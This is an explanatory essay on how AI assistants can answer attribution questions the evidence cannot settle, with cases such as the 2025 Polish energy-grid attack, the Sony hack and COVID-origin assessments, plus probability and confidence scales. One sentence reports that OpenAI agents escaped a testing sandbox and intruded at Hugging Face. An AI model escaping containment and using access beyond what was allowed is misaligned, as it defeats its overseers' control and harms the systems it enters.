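# How AI assistants should answer attribution questions that the evidence cannot settle

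## What attribution questions are, and why some cannot be settled

Attribution means linking an act, a text or an artefact to the person, group, state or machine behind it. Police officers do this when they match a bullet to a gun, and art historians do it when they assign an unsigned painting to a workshop. People now also put such questions to AI assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer in ordinary language. Some people ask who carried out a cyber attack. Others ask about authorship, meaning who wrote a text that is unsigned or signed with a false name. Investigators often use stylometry to answer that question, identifying writers by measurable habits such as sentence length or how often they use certain small words. Questions of provenance concern where a text, picture or recording came from and how it was made or altered. The most common one today is whether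 an AI system generated it.

Often the evidence does not bring any one answer close to certainty. The assistant can then name the likeliest culprit, give a probability and say how good the evidence behind it is, or decline to name anyone. A question can be unsettled even when one answer is clearly likelier than the others. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, objected to sorting cases into solved and unsolvable. They argued that attribution comes in degrees and that an investigation reduces uncertainty without always removing it.

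### The levels of a cyber attribution

After a cyber attack, "Who did it?" can refer to at least four things: the machine the attack came from, the person who carried it out, the group that person works with, and the state or other sponsor the group acts for. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) uses three levels (machine, perpetrator and ultimately responsible party) and shows with an invented case how much the answers can differ.

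In Lin's case, someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose owner, Karen, is eighty-four. An intruder has hijacked her machine from Greece, where George typed the commands. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Sergey and Ivan had dinner two weeks before the attack. They did not discuss hacking, but Ivan mentioned that something going on at a Defense Department site in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

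Each step up needs different evidence. Network logs lead to Karen's computer and perhaps to the one in Greece, but they cannot show that George was using it, because a thief could have used his login. Lin compares this to a car that kills a pedestrian, where the registration identifies the owner but not the driver. Identifying George also does not reveal who gave him the job. Even a complete account of events might not settle which state is responsible. Lin points out that one could make a plausible case against Greece, China or Russia, because states have not agreed how much involvement makes a government responsible. In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts similarly warned that an attack's origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. Their text appears in UNIDIR's *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible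 State behavior* (2019).

Most published attributions name only a group. Analysts usually compare an attack's technical traces, such as internet addresses, and the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), or characteristic ways of working, with those of known threat actors (Hussain and Petrova, *Threat Actor Attribution Applying a Tactics–Techniques–Procedures Approach*, 2026). A threat actor is a person or group that carries out cyber attacks, and the public often knows it only by a label that a security firm chose. Different firms choose different labels. After attackers struck Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025, the country's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, linked the servers and routers they had used to a cluster of activity that Cisco calls Static Tundra, CrowdStrike calls Berserk Bear, Microsoft calls Ghost Blizzard and Symantec calls Dragonfly (*Energy Sector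 Incident Report*, 2026). All four names refer to a pattern of past attacks and don't identify a person or an employer.

### Five reasons a question stays open

Several different obstacles to attribution turned up in the Polish case. The attackers aimed to destroy rather than to spy, and they hit more than thirty wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

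Sometimes the evidence is missing. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed a further attack that month, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers briefly shut down its steam turbine. CERT Polska used logs to identify the device they had operated from, an industrial controller with a built-in mobile modem. The device was damaged and a laboratory could recover no data from it, so investigators could not use it to trace the operator. Evidence can also be missing because it never existed. One of the destructive scripts in the December attacks was probably written by a large language model, and CERT Polska did not use it for attribution because it had no distinctive features.

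The evidence for an attribution may exist but be secret. In July 2026 the British government announced in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that it and the EU's member states attributed the attack on Poland's grid to Centre 16 of the FSB. In its *Cyber / Russia* statement, the European Union likewise accused the Centre of sabotaging Polish heat and power plants. Neither text gives the evidence. Governments can draw on intercepted calls and informants, but they seldom publish such evidence for fear of losing the source, so an outsider has to decide how far to trust the accuser.

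Clues may also conflict. CERT Polska linked the infrastructure to Static Tundra, but the security firm ESET studied the wiper, the program the attackers used to erase data, and attributed it with medium confidence to Sandworm, a different Russia-aligned group. ESET noted that the wiper and the way the attackers spread it through a network resembled earlier Sandworm operations, and that Sandworm often targets energy companies. As evidence against the attribution, ESET noted that Sandworm's past attacks in Poland had usually been covert. CERT Polska found the same resemblances too general to say whether Sandworm had taken any part. In June 2026 the Polish news article *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę* reported that ESET's latest review still named Sandworm with medium confidence.

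Both may be right, since ESET did not see the original break-in and allowed that another group might have done the preparatory work. Britain equates Static Tundra with the FSB's Centre 16, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, while analysts commonly tie Sandworm to Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. The dispute is therefore about which group did it, and either answer points to Russia as the country behind it. Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as an inquiry moves from technical matters to political ones. That is a fair rule of thumb, but a political question can have a firmer answer than a more technical one.

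Attackers can also forge clues. Rid and Buchanan note that investigators often rely on the language settings in malicious code and the hours when attackers seem to be working, both of which are easy to fake. A false flag is evidence planted to make someone else look responsible. The standard example is the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Technical clues and an obvious political motive first led analysts to North Korea, but intelligence held by the FBI later led to a high-confidence attribution to Russia, according to E-International Relations. The possibility of forgery weakens even genuine clues, because forged ones would look much the same.

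Finally, the true culprit may not be on anyone's list. Researchers call this an open candidate set, and it requires a share of the probability for "someone else". Automated tools tend to leave that share out. Hussain and Petrova describe an earlier system that matched malware to attackers with 89% accuracy, choosing among twelve groups. Given a file from a thirteenth group, such a system will still return one of the twelve. People make a subtler form of this mistake. One of ESET's arguments for Sandworm was that it knew of no other recently active group that had used wipers against targets in the European Union. Yet if Static Tundra did carry out the Polish attack, this was its first publicly described act of destruction, and reasoning by elimination misses such newcomers. The culprit may also be something other than a criminal gang or spy agency. In July 2026, the intruder at Hugging Face,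 a platform for sharing AI models, proved to be a set of OpenAI's own agents, as SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reported.

### Unsettled for everyone, or only for this assistant

An assistant may be unable to answer an attribution question for several reasons. If the only record of an operator was in a controller that no laboratory can read, nobody can use that record to identify the operator. In other cases, a government may know the answer from an intercepted phone call that it hasn't made public. The answer may also be public but unknown to the assistant.

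That last position is common because language models are trained on data that end at a cutoff date. A model without web search whose data end in March 2026 could accurately describe the disagreement between CERT Polska and ESET, but it would have no information about the British and European accusation in July or the damaged controller that CERT Polska reported in August. It would therefore have no basis for saying "Nobody has established who did it", though it could truthfully say "As of March 2026, investigators disagreed". The difference matters most soon after an attack because, as Lin observes, early judgements rest on less information and generally deserve less belief than later ones.

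Tools limit an assistant in the same way. An assistant that receives a screenshot of a photograph cannot read the camera data in the original file, but the user may have that file on a laptop. The assistant can help by telling the user where to look.

### The vocabulary, and an invented hospital breach

An invented example can be used to compare the three answers. Attackers break into a hospital's network using a malware loader, a small program that installs other malicious programs. Security researchers had already reported this loader in attacks by a threat actor called group A. No government or security firm has accused anyone of the hospital breach. A careful analyst weighs the public evidence and estimates a 72% chance that group A was responsible, an 8% chance that it was another known threat actor, group B, and a 20% chance that it was someone else.

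If a security firm had already blamed group A, an assistant could say, "The firm attributes the breach to group A." This is *relayed attribution*, which reports a named party's accusation without adding a judgement. If the assistant says, "The loader suggests group A," it is making an *inferred attribution*, its own conclusion from evidence. Nobody has made an accusation about the hospital, so any name the assistant gives will be inferred.

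The analyst's 72% is a *probability*, a measure of how likely a claim is to be true. *Confidence* is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are. A person can give heads a 50% probability with high confidence after tossing a coin a thousand times, but give a stranger's vote the same probability with very little confidence. ESET expressed "medium confidence" in its attribution to Sandworm but gave no percentage, so readers learned something about the quality of its evidence and reasoning but had to guess the probability.

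Three further terms concern how evidence changes a probability, and a smaller puzzle makes the arithmetic easy to see. An office receives an anonymous letter that only Anna or Ben could have written. In the past Anna has written three such letters for every one of Ben's. That is the *base rate*, how common something is before anyone considers the evidence in the case. The new letter contains the word "whilst", which appears in 60% of Ben's letters and 10% of Anna's. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if one suspect did it than if the other did, so it comes to 6 in Ben's favour. *Bayes' rule*, in its odds form, combines the two:

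odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds on Ben against Anna were 1 to 3. Multiplying them by 6 gives 2 to 1, so Ben's probability is now 67%. The clue was strong, but the base rate kept it from being decisive. Now suppose that a visitor could also have written the letter, and that the probability that one did is 40%, given all the evidence. Ben is still twice as likely as Anna, but his probability drops to 40% and hers to 20%. The hospital figures follow the same pattern. Group A leads group B by 9 to 1, and most of the doubt about group A comes from the 20% chance that it was someone else.

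*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If an analyst gives the leading suspect a 72% probability of guilt in each of a hundred cases, about seventy-two of those suspects should turn out to be guilty. We cannot tell from a single case whether an analyst is well calibrated. A well-calibrated analyst can still be uninformative. For example, one who always quotes the base rate may be perfectly calibrated but never help distinguish one case from another.

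*Abstention* means declining to answer, or giving only the part of an answer that the evidence supports. For example, an assistant partly abstains when it describes the loader but leaves open who was responsible.

Suppose, then, that a user asks who attacked the hospital, and that the assistant has reached the same estimate as the analyst.

An assistant that names the most likely culprit might write, "Group A most likely carried out the breach. The attackers used a malware loader that researchers have reported in group A's earlier attacks."

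An assistant that gives probabilities might write: "Group A is the most likely culprit, at about 72%. I put about 8% on group B and 20% on someone else. My confidence is low because the estimate depends mainly on one tool."

An assistant that declines to attribute the attack might write, "The public evidence does not show who broke into the hospital, so I won't name a suspect. The attackers used a loader that researchers have seen before, but other attackers could have obtained it. The hospital's network logs might narrow the list of suspects."

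If the analyst's figures are well calibrated, naming group A will be wrong in about 28 of every 100 cases like this one.

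## The case for naming the most likely culprit

Defenders of naming can accept that error rate because people who ask who attacked a hospital often have to make a decision before there is proof. Suppose the user runs the network of a second hospital in the same city. She has one evening to check whether the same attackers are already inside it, and different groups leave different traces. If the assistant answers "most likely group A", she knows which traces to look for first. "The evidence is inconclusive" would also be true, but she would have to choose where to start with less information.

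Rid and Buchanan support this argument from usefulness by treating attribution as a matter of degree. An investigator can then ask whether the answer is good enough for the purpose at hand, rather than whether the case is solved. They write that governments decide "when attribution is good enough for action". Almost any response to an attack requires some view of who did it, and in a crisis the people in charge may have to act before the investigation is finished. Identifying a likely culprit also helps defenders infer the intruder's motive, and so better guess what it will try next.

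A little arithmetic shows what "good enough" means. Let p be the probability that the name is right, B the benefit of acting on a right name and C the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting is better than doing nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

At the hospital analyst's 72%, naming group A is worthwhile as long as the harm from a wrong name is less than about 2.6 times the benefit of a right one. A search for group A's tools easily meets this condition, because a wrong name wastes an evening and a right one might stop an attack. Telling a newspaper that group A shut down a hospital probably doesn't meet it. The argument is therefore strongest when the user's next step takes little effort, stays private and is easy to undo.

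### What naming in public achieves

States have further reasons to name attackers. In 2018 the White House and the US Defense Department published strategies that promised more public attribution to deter and embarrass enemies, according to C4ISRNET's *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US* (2018). *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, gives similar reasons: a government can mark conduct as inappropriate, discourage more of it and alert others to the threat. The practice is well established enough that the study could compare 164 official attributions by four countries, 109 of them by the United States.

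The evidence that naming culprits deters them is mixed. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report tying a long espionage campaign to a unit of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan recount that the activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until almost 160 days after the report. But the operators of another campaign, NetTraveler, moved their servers to Hong Kong after being exposed and carried on. Two other groups withdrew after the firm Kaspersky described their operations without naming a suspect or even a country, so the technical details must have been enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indicting Russia’s Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit* judged that the US charges were unlikely to change how Russia operates, though they showed allies that Washington would eventually hold Russia to account.

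The argument from deterrence barely applies to an assistant, since answering one person's question deters nobody, but the argument from informing people does apply. Rid and Buchanan point out that administrators can block an attacker's servers once someone has published the addresses, and that other researchers can correct and extend a published finding. Private firms do much of this work. Eichensehr writes in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that their attributions are often faster and more detailed than official ones, and that they cover attacks governments don't comment on. An assistant can share those findings with someone who would never read a security firm's report.

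If an assistant declines to name a likely culprit, the user will probably search elsewhere and may find a worse answer. That is an assumption about user behaviour, but the Sony Pictures hack gives an idea of what users might find.

### The Sony Pictures hack

In late November 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace stole large amounts of data from Sony Pictures and disabled thousands of its computers. It later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI announced, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, that the North Korean government was responsible. The FBI gave three grounds. The data-wiping malware resembled earlier programs by North Korean hackers. Internet addresses coded into the malware had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools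 resembled those used against South Korean banks and media in March 2013. The FBI added that it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources.

Krebs (2014) reported that many security experts accepted the conclusion but some well-known ones did not. Rogers (2014), in *Why I still dont think it’s likely that North Korea hacked Sony*, challenged each of the grounds. He argued that similar code need not have the same author, because criminals sell, leak and copy malware. The published addresses mostly belonged to open relays in countries such as Thailand, Poland and Bolivia, which ordinary criminals also used. Rogers also objected that the first and third grounds were the same evidence presented twice. Double counting would seriously distort any calculation with Bayes' rule, since a clue with a likelihood ratio of 6 would multiply the odds by 36 instead of 6.

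The security writer Bruce Schneier was also unconvinced. In *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?* (2014), he set out five explanations, from a North Korean military operation to an insider, and added that the truth might be something else. He allowed that the government might have secret intercepts, but recalled that it had also asked for trust over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. He also saw a reason for the government to overstate its confidence, since even a wrong accusation could warn attackers that the United States will identify them. He told AFP that "it makes sense for us to pretend we know" even without knowing (*Doubts remain on North Korea role in Sony attack*, 2014).

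Other doubters named different suspects. The consulting firm Taia Global studied the hackers' messages and thought the writers were more likely Russian than North Korean, according to Reuters' *U.S. suspects North Korea had help attacking Sony Pictures* (2014). *Cyber security firm blames insiders for Sony hack* (Rayman, 2014) reported that the security firm Norse blamed six individuals, including at least one former employee whom Sony had laid off that May. FBI agents listened to Norse's case for three hours, and an official afterwards called its evidence "narrow", according to TVNewsCheck's *FBI rejects alternate Sony hack theory*.

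In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, disclosed that the hackers had usually hidden behind relays but had several times "got sloppy" and connected directly, from addresses that only North Korea used. He expressed "very high confidence" in the attribution and said that a red team, a group of analysts told to look for other explanations, had reached the same conclusion. Just Security's *Text of FBI Director's Remarks* also records that the FBI would not release everything because it expected to need the same methods again. By September 2015 Schneier had changed his mind, which he credited to a press article about the government's response in *Good Article on the Sony Attack* (Schneier, 2015).

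The fullest public account came in September 2018, when prosecutors unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), written by an FBI agent, drew on about 100 search warrants for some 1,000 email and social media accounts, and on about 85 formal requests to foreign countries. The hackers had reused devices, accounts and distinctive code, which tied the Sony attack to the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and to WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in 2017. Shields reported that the hackers often used the relays, but that some of their activity came straight from a block of 1,024 internet addresses registered to a company in Pyongyang. In several attacks, the hackers used accounts under a false name that had many links to accounts Park used in his own name while working for a North Korean front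 company.

The FBI named the responsible state almost four years before prosecutors publicly named one of the hackers. Anyone who had refused to name a culprit until the later evidence appeared would have spent those years without an answer that now looks right. The doubters made reasonable criticisms of what the FBI had published, but the FBI knew more than it published. An assistant in December 2014 would have had only the public evidence, as the doubters did. The case therefore supports giving weight to an accuser with access to unpublished evidence. It gives much less support to drawing conclusions from public clues alone, which is how suspicion fell on a person who had recently lost a job.

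One success cannot show how often early naming goes wrong, and Sony is an easy example to pick now that the outcome is known. No trial has tested the evidence, and Park was thought to be in North Korea when the charges became public, according to AP's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018). A complaint has to show only probable cause, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* notes that Park is presumed innocent. Most of the support for the FBI's accusation comes from the FBI itself, although private researchers had separately traced several of the attacks to one team, which they called the Lazarus Group.

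### Relaying, endorsing and inferring

Suppose someone had asked an assistant in the last week of December 2014 who hacked Sony. The assistant could have relayed the accusation by saying "The FBI says that North Korea did it", which is accurate if the FBI said so, or endorsed it by saying "North Korea did it", which is accurate only if the FBI was right. It could have had some grounds for believing the FBI, such as the bureau's access to intercepts or the weakness of rival theories, but it could not have examined the secret evidence.

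If the FBI had said nothing, the assistant would have had to infer a culprit from reused code, traces of Korean in the malware and the plot of a film. Schneier warned that with clues like these, analysts tend to choose the ones that fit a story they already believe. When the assistant infers a name, there is also no accuser who saw more evidence than the public did and who can be asked to defend or withdraw the charge. All three answers name North Korea, so the name is about equally useful to the user in each. But the assistant needs to know far more to be right when it infers a culprit than when it relays an accusation, so the case for naming one is weaker when it infers.

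An attribution can become reasonable to endorse over time. Since the 2018 complaint, for example, an assistant has had good grounds to say in its own voice that North Korea was very probably behind the Sony attack.

Relaying can still do harm. "A security firm says that a former employee helped attack Sony" was an accurate report in December 2014, and the law may treat someone who repeats an accusation much like the person who first made it. A good relayed answer therefore gives the accuser, the date, the evidence and any dispute. For last December's attack on Poland's energy sector it might run:

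In July 2026 Britain and the EU's member states blamed Centre 16 of Russia's FSB without publishing their evidence. Poland's CERT had linked the attackers' servers to a group that Britain equates with Centre 16. But the security firm ESET attributes the data-wiping program, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, a different Russia-aligned group.

The accuser's name helps readers judge access and motive. Sony, for instance, had reason to welcome a foreign culprit, which the law professor Jonathan Zittrain thought might give it some protection from lawsuits. The date helps show how much anyone could have known. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* urges states to explain and justify their attributions, and when they don't, the assistant should point that out. It should also be careful about counting accusers, because security firms sometimes copy one another.

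None of this helps with the hospital breach, where the assistant can only infer. Defenders of naming can reply that professionals infer culprits all the time and have rules for doing it. Under Microsoft's published rule, analysts give a new cluster of activity a temporary label, "Storm" followed by a four-digit number. They keep that label until they have high confidence about the origin or identity of whoever is behind the activity, and then either give the cluster a permanent name or merge it into a group they already track. Microsoft can accuse a country through the permanent name. It uses "Blizzard" for Russia, so it blames Russia when it uses the name Ghost Blizzard for the group that CERT Polska linked to the Polish attack.

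This is Microsoft's account of its own practice, and outsiders cannot see how strictly its analysts follow it. But it shows that a large firm considers a test necessary before naming anyone. The hospital estimate, with its low confidence, would probably fail that test.

### When silence misleads

Critics object that people repeat a name without its caveats. The assistant writes "most likely group A", the user tells a colleague "group A", and the board never hears about the doubt. Defenders of naming reply that silence can mislead too. An assistant that declined today to say who attacked Sony would imply that North Korea and a laid-off employee were equally likely culprits, which would misrepresent the evidence and be unfair to the employee. The situation is common, since investigators have by now attributed much of the significant activity, according to Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber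 attacks*.

The reply works only where someone has already made a well-supported attribution. In the hospital case no one has, so an assistant that stays silent withholds only its own estimate, and the argument for naming a group depends on what the user can do with that estimate. Rid and Buchanan would want even a useful name to be qualified. They ask governments and security firms to use words of estimative probability, such as "likely", and argue that being honest about an assessment's limits makes it more credible. An assistant that follows them would keep "most likely" in the same sentence as "group A", so that a user who copies the name has to remove the qualifier deliberately.

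## The case for giving a probability and a level of confidence

A qualifier such as "likely" helps only if the writer and the reader have roughly the same probability in mind. Intelligence agencies have struggled with this for decades because their analysts write for officials who have to act on incomplete evidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015, later amended). The directive binds only government analysts, but an assistant could follow most of it.

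### Why the standard exists

In October 2002, US agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that attached levels of confidence to its judgements without explaining what the levels meant. The judgements proved wrong when searches after the 2003 invasion found no such weapons. According to a National Intelligence University study written in 2019 and released by ODNI (2024), the Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a reform law in 2004. The law required someone to check whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence". In 2007, Directive 203 required analysts to state their level of confidence and the basis for it. But it didn't define the levels, so each agency settled on its own definitions.

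Senior officials complained that they couldn't follow reports that put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the writers of the President's Daily Brief to state the two separately, and the 2015 revision extended that rule to every agency. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried using two scales in 1976, with a percentage for the probability of each judgement and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but it dropped the experiment.

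The directive's most recent revision, which ODNI dates to June 2023, seems to have changed little. The latest amendment requires agency heads to give analysts yearly training in the standards, and an earlier one concerned the ombudsman who hears complaints about biased analysis. The rules on uncertainty are still those of 2015.

### Seven bands of probability

The directive gives analysts seven terms for probability, each with a synonym and a range of percentages. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. The table shows the two scales side by side.

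| US term (and synonym) | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (remote) | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely (highly improbable) | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely (improbable) | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance (roughly even odds) | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely (probable) | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
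| Very likely (highly probable) | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain (nearly certain) | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The American bands touch, but the British ones have gaps between them, and no British term covers exactly 50%. The scales differ most near the middle, where an American analyst would call a 42% chance "unlikely" and a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more alarming.

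In the hospital case, group A's 72% is "likely" on both the British and American scales. Group B's 8% is "very unlikely" on the American scale but falls between two bands on the British one. The 20% for someone else is "highly unlikely" on the British scale and on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" on the American one. Readers may be using either scale or, more probably, neither, so the assistant should give the number along with the word.

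Probability terms can be used for attribution even though the event has already happened. Group A either broke into the hospital or it didn't, but the 72% describes how far the evidence supports one answer, and evidence about the past can be as incomplete as evidence about the future. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* notes a debate over using such terms to assign responsibility for a past event rather than to forecast one. The British yardstick, however, explicitly covers events that have already occurred, and the UK government describes explaining past events as one of the two purposes of intelligence assessment.

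### What confidence measures

Under the directive, an analyst's confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's own understanding of the topic. The text doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. The best-known definitions come from a scale that ODNI has published in its reports, and security firms have borrowed them. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts them for cyber attribution with minor changes:

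- High confidence means that several good sources agree, the reasoning is sound, few gaps or assumptions remain, and the analysts have considered alternatives and see little chance of deception. The judgement may still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for a higher rating. Some of it may point the other way.
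- Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary, old, poorly corroborated or of doubtful reliability, or that the conclusion depends on many assumptions. The chance of deception may be high.

A false flag can make a wrong attribution look well supported. In 2018, US intelligence officials produced *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which ODNI describes as a set of best practices with a simple rubric for attributing attacks when the information is incomplete or contradictory.

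The hospital attribution deserves low confidence because it rests on one kind of evidence, so a single discovery could change it substantially. Suppose group A carries out one in five attacks of this type, which makes the odds on it 1 to 4 before anyone looks at the evidence. To reach 72%, the analyst must have treated the loader as about ten times more probable if group A was the attacker than if anyone else was. If the loader turned out to be on sale in a criminal forum, and the right likelihood ratio was 3, the odds would become 3 to 4. Group A's probability would fall to 43%, moving the judgement from "likely" to "unlikely" on the American scale.

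A second analyst might also arrive at 72%, but from server records, working hours, a ransom note and the loader together. If the loader turned out to be on sale, that estimate would change much less than the first analyst's. A reader given only the 72% would miss this difference. British guidance notes that a confidence rating can show how susceptible a judgement is to change.

### The hospital answer in standard form

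An assistant that followed the directive might answer the user's question like this:

> Group A probably carried out the breach. I put the chance at about 72%, with about 8% for group B and 20% for someone else. I have low confidence in this estimate, which depends mainly on a malware loader that researchers have reported in group A's earlier attacks. I am assuming that few other attackers have it. If it is on sale or has leaked, group A becomes much less likely. No government or security firm has publicly accused anyone. The hospital's network logs could change the estimate, especially if they show which servers the attackers used.

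The answer opens with its main judgement, as the directive requires, and gives the probability and the confidence level in separate sentences. The second paragraph separates what researchers have reported from what the assistant assumes, and explains what would follow if the assumption were false. Analysts must also consider plausible alternatives, which here are group B and an attacker nobody has thought of. The logs are what the directive calls an indicator, something that would change the judgement if it came to light.

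A worse answer can sound more professional:

> We assess with moderate confidence that group A is highly likely to have attacked the hospital, although group B might have been involved. The methods match group A's previous operations.

| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "with moderate confidence ... highly likely" | It puts a confidence level and a probability in one sentence, so readers may take them for a single measure. |
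| "moderate confidence" | One tool without corroboration supports only low confidence, and the answer gives no reason for the rating. |
| "highly likely" | This overstates 72%. The British term starts at about 80%, and the American scale doesn't include it. |
| "might have been involved" | "Might" fits any probability above zero. |
| "The methods match" | This presents a judgement as an observation and turns one shared program into several methods. |
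| Nothing about other attackers | The 20% chance that it was someone else has disappeared. |
| Nothing about further evidence | The user can't tell what to check next. |

Officials sometimes depart from the scale too. James Comey attributed the Sony hack to North Korea with "very high confidence", a level the usual scale doesn't have.

### A question on which agencies disagreed

The origin of COVID-19 shows how probability and confidence can differ in practice. As can happen with a network attack, there are rival explanations and too little evidence to decide between them. ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) reports that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments, judged with low confidence that the first infection most likely came from an animal. One agency judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was most likely.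 Analysts at three more agencies couldn't agree on either explanation.

The agencies disagreed without either side having a decisive document. During the review, analysts spent two days comparing the available reports with both hypotheses. They found that most fitted both and considered the rest unreliable. A report that is equally probable under either hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds. Analysts therefore relied more on general considerations. Those who favoured an animal source pointed to earlier outbreaks that had begun in animals and to the large number of hunters, farmers and traders who handle animals. Those who favoured a laboratory pointed to risky coronavirus research in Wuhan, where the first known cases appeared.

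ODNI (2023) reported that the Department of Energy and the FBI both thought a laboratory incident most likely, though for different reasons. ProPublica, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the department held this view with low confidence and the FBI with moderate confidence. The two agencies favored the same explanation but rated the support for it differently.

The CIA was undecided in 2023. In January 2025 it announced that a laboratory origin was more likely, with low confidence, and Fortune (2025) reported that the change did not come from new intelligence. U.S. Right To Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes an internal memo from the same month. According to the memo, two agencies had altered their confidence in some of their judgements because of new reporting, but the four agencies and the council that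 favoured an animal origin still did so, and the FBI and the Department of Energy still favoured a laboratory. An agency can therefore reach a different conclusion without new evidence, or keep its conclusion and change only its confidence when new evidence arrives.

None of these agencies published a percentage. "Most likely" could mean 51% or 80%, so outsiders can't tell whether the FBI thought a laboratory origin was more probable than the Department of Energy did or only had more confidence in its evidence. The 2021 assessment also put a confidence level and a probability in one sentence, which ODNI's own directive had banned six years earlier. It reported that most agencies judged "with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered".

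### What the two measures let a user do

The strongest argument for this kind of answer is that an assistant seldom knows what its user will do with a name. A 72% chance is enough for the network administrator at the second hospital to start her search, but probably not for a reporter to print group A's name. Both can use the same answer, because each can weigh the consequences of being wrong. If the assistant gives only a name, it has in effect decided for both of them how likely an attribution must be before they act on it.

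The word "likely" on its own is less useful than a probability for deciding whether to act. On the American scale, it covers everything from 55% to 80%. At 55%, acting is worthwhile only if a wrong name does less than 1.2 times as much harm as a right one does good. At 80%, the limit is 4 times. A user whose ratio of harm to good falls between those limits can't tell from the word whether to act.

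The confidence level helps the administrator with a different decision, whether to look for more evidence first. If confidence is low because of one unchecked assumption, she knows what to check. She could ask a colleague whether the loader is on sale and, if it is, widen her search that evening. If confidence in the same 72% is high, another hour of research would probably change little, and she might as well start.

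Probabilities also let people check an assistant's calibration. Even "likely" can be scored because it stands for a range of 55% to 80%, whereas "group A may have been involved" gives no range to score. The directive cites later checking as a reason for clear language, and ODNI tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong".

Probabilities are harder to score for attribution than for weather forecasts, though. Prosecutors took almost four years to charge anyone over the Sony hack, and in many cases the truth never comes out. The cases that investigators do resolve may be the easier ones, which would make an assistant look more accurate than it is. Models' own percentages also need to be tested for reliability, since a program can print "72%" without basing the number on any evidence.

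### Invented precision

Critics of numerical answers say the second digit of 72% is made up. No one has counted a hundred hospital breaches with this loader, and an analyst who started from a slightly different base rate would have got 68% or 75%. The British government uses words instead of numbers because, according to its guidance, most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% could make them look overly precise.

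The criticism of the second digit is fair, and rounding answers it. At 70% the acceptable ratio of harm to benefit is about 2.3, compared with 2.6 at 72%, and few users know their own harms and benefits precisely enough to notice the difference. "About 70%" or "somewhere between 60% and 80%" therefore loses almost no useful information. Replacing the number with "likely" loses more, because the word covers ratios from 1.2 to 4. The analyst also still has to judge which band the probability falls in, so someone who can't say whether the chance is nearer 50% or 90% can't properly choose "likely" either.

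Rounding doesn't help if the whole estimate is a guess. The figures for the hospital depend on a base rate and a likelihood ratio that somebody had to supply, and an error in either could change the result by far more than two points. An assistant can answer this part of the objection only by showing where its number came from and how much it would change if an assumption were wrong. If it can't do that, it has no good reason to give a number.

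### What analysts mean by "confidence"

The objection to confidence levels is better documented. The study ODNI released begins by arguing that it is time to refine or replace them. By its account, most US agencies agreed on three levels but not on how to choose among them. All put the most weight on the quality of their sources, but some also considered the number and nature of their assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Two agencies with identical evidence could therefore report different levels of confidence without disagreeing about the case.

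Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most reports. If they did, readers learned little from the level, because it rarely distinguished one report from another. The rule about separate sentences didn't end the confusion, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018.

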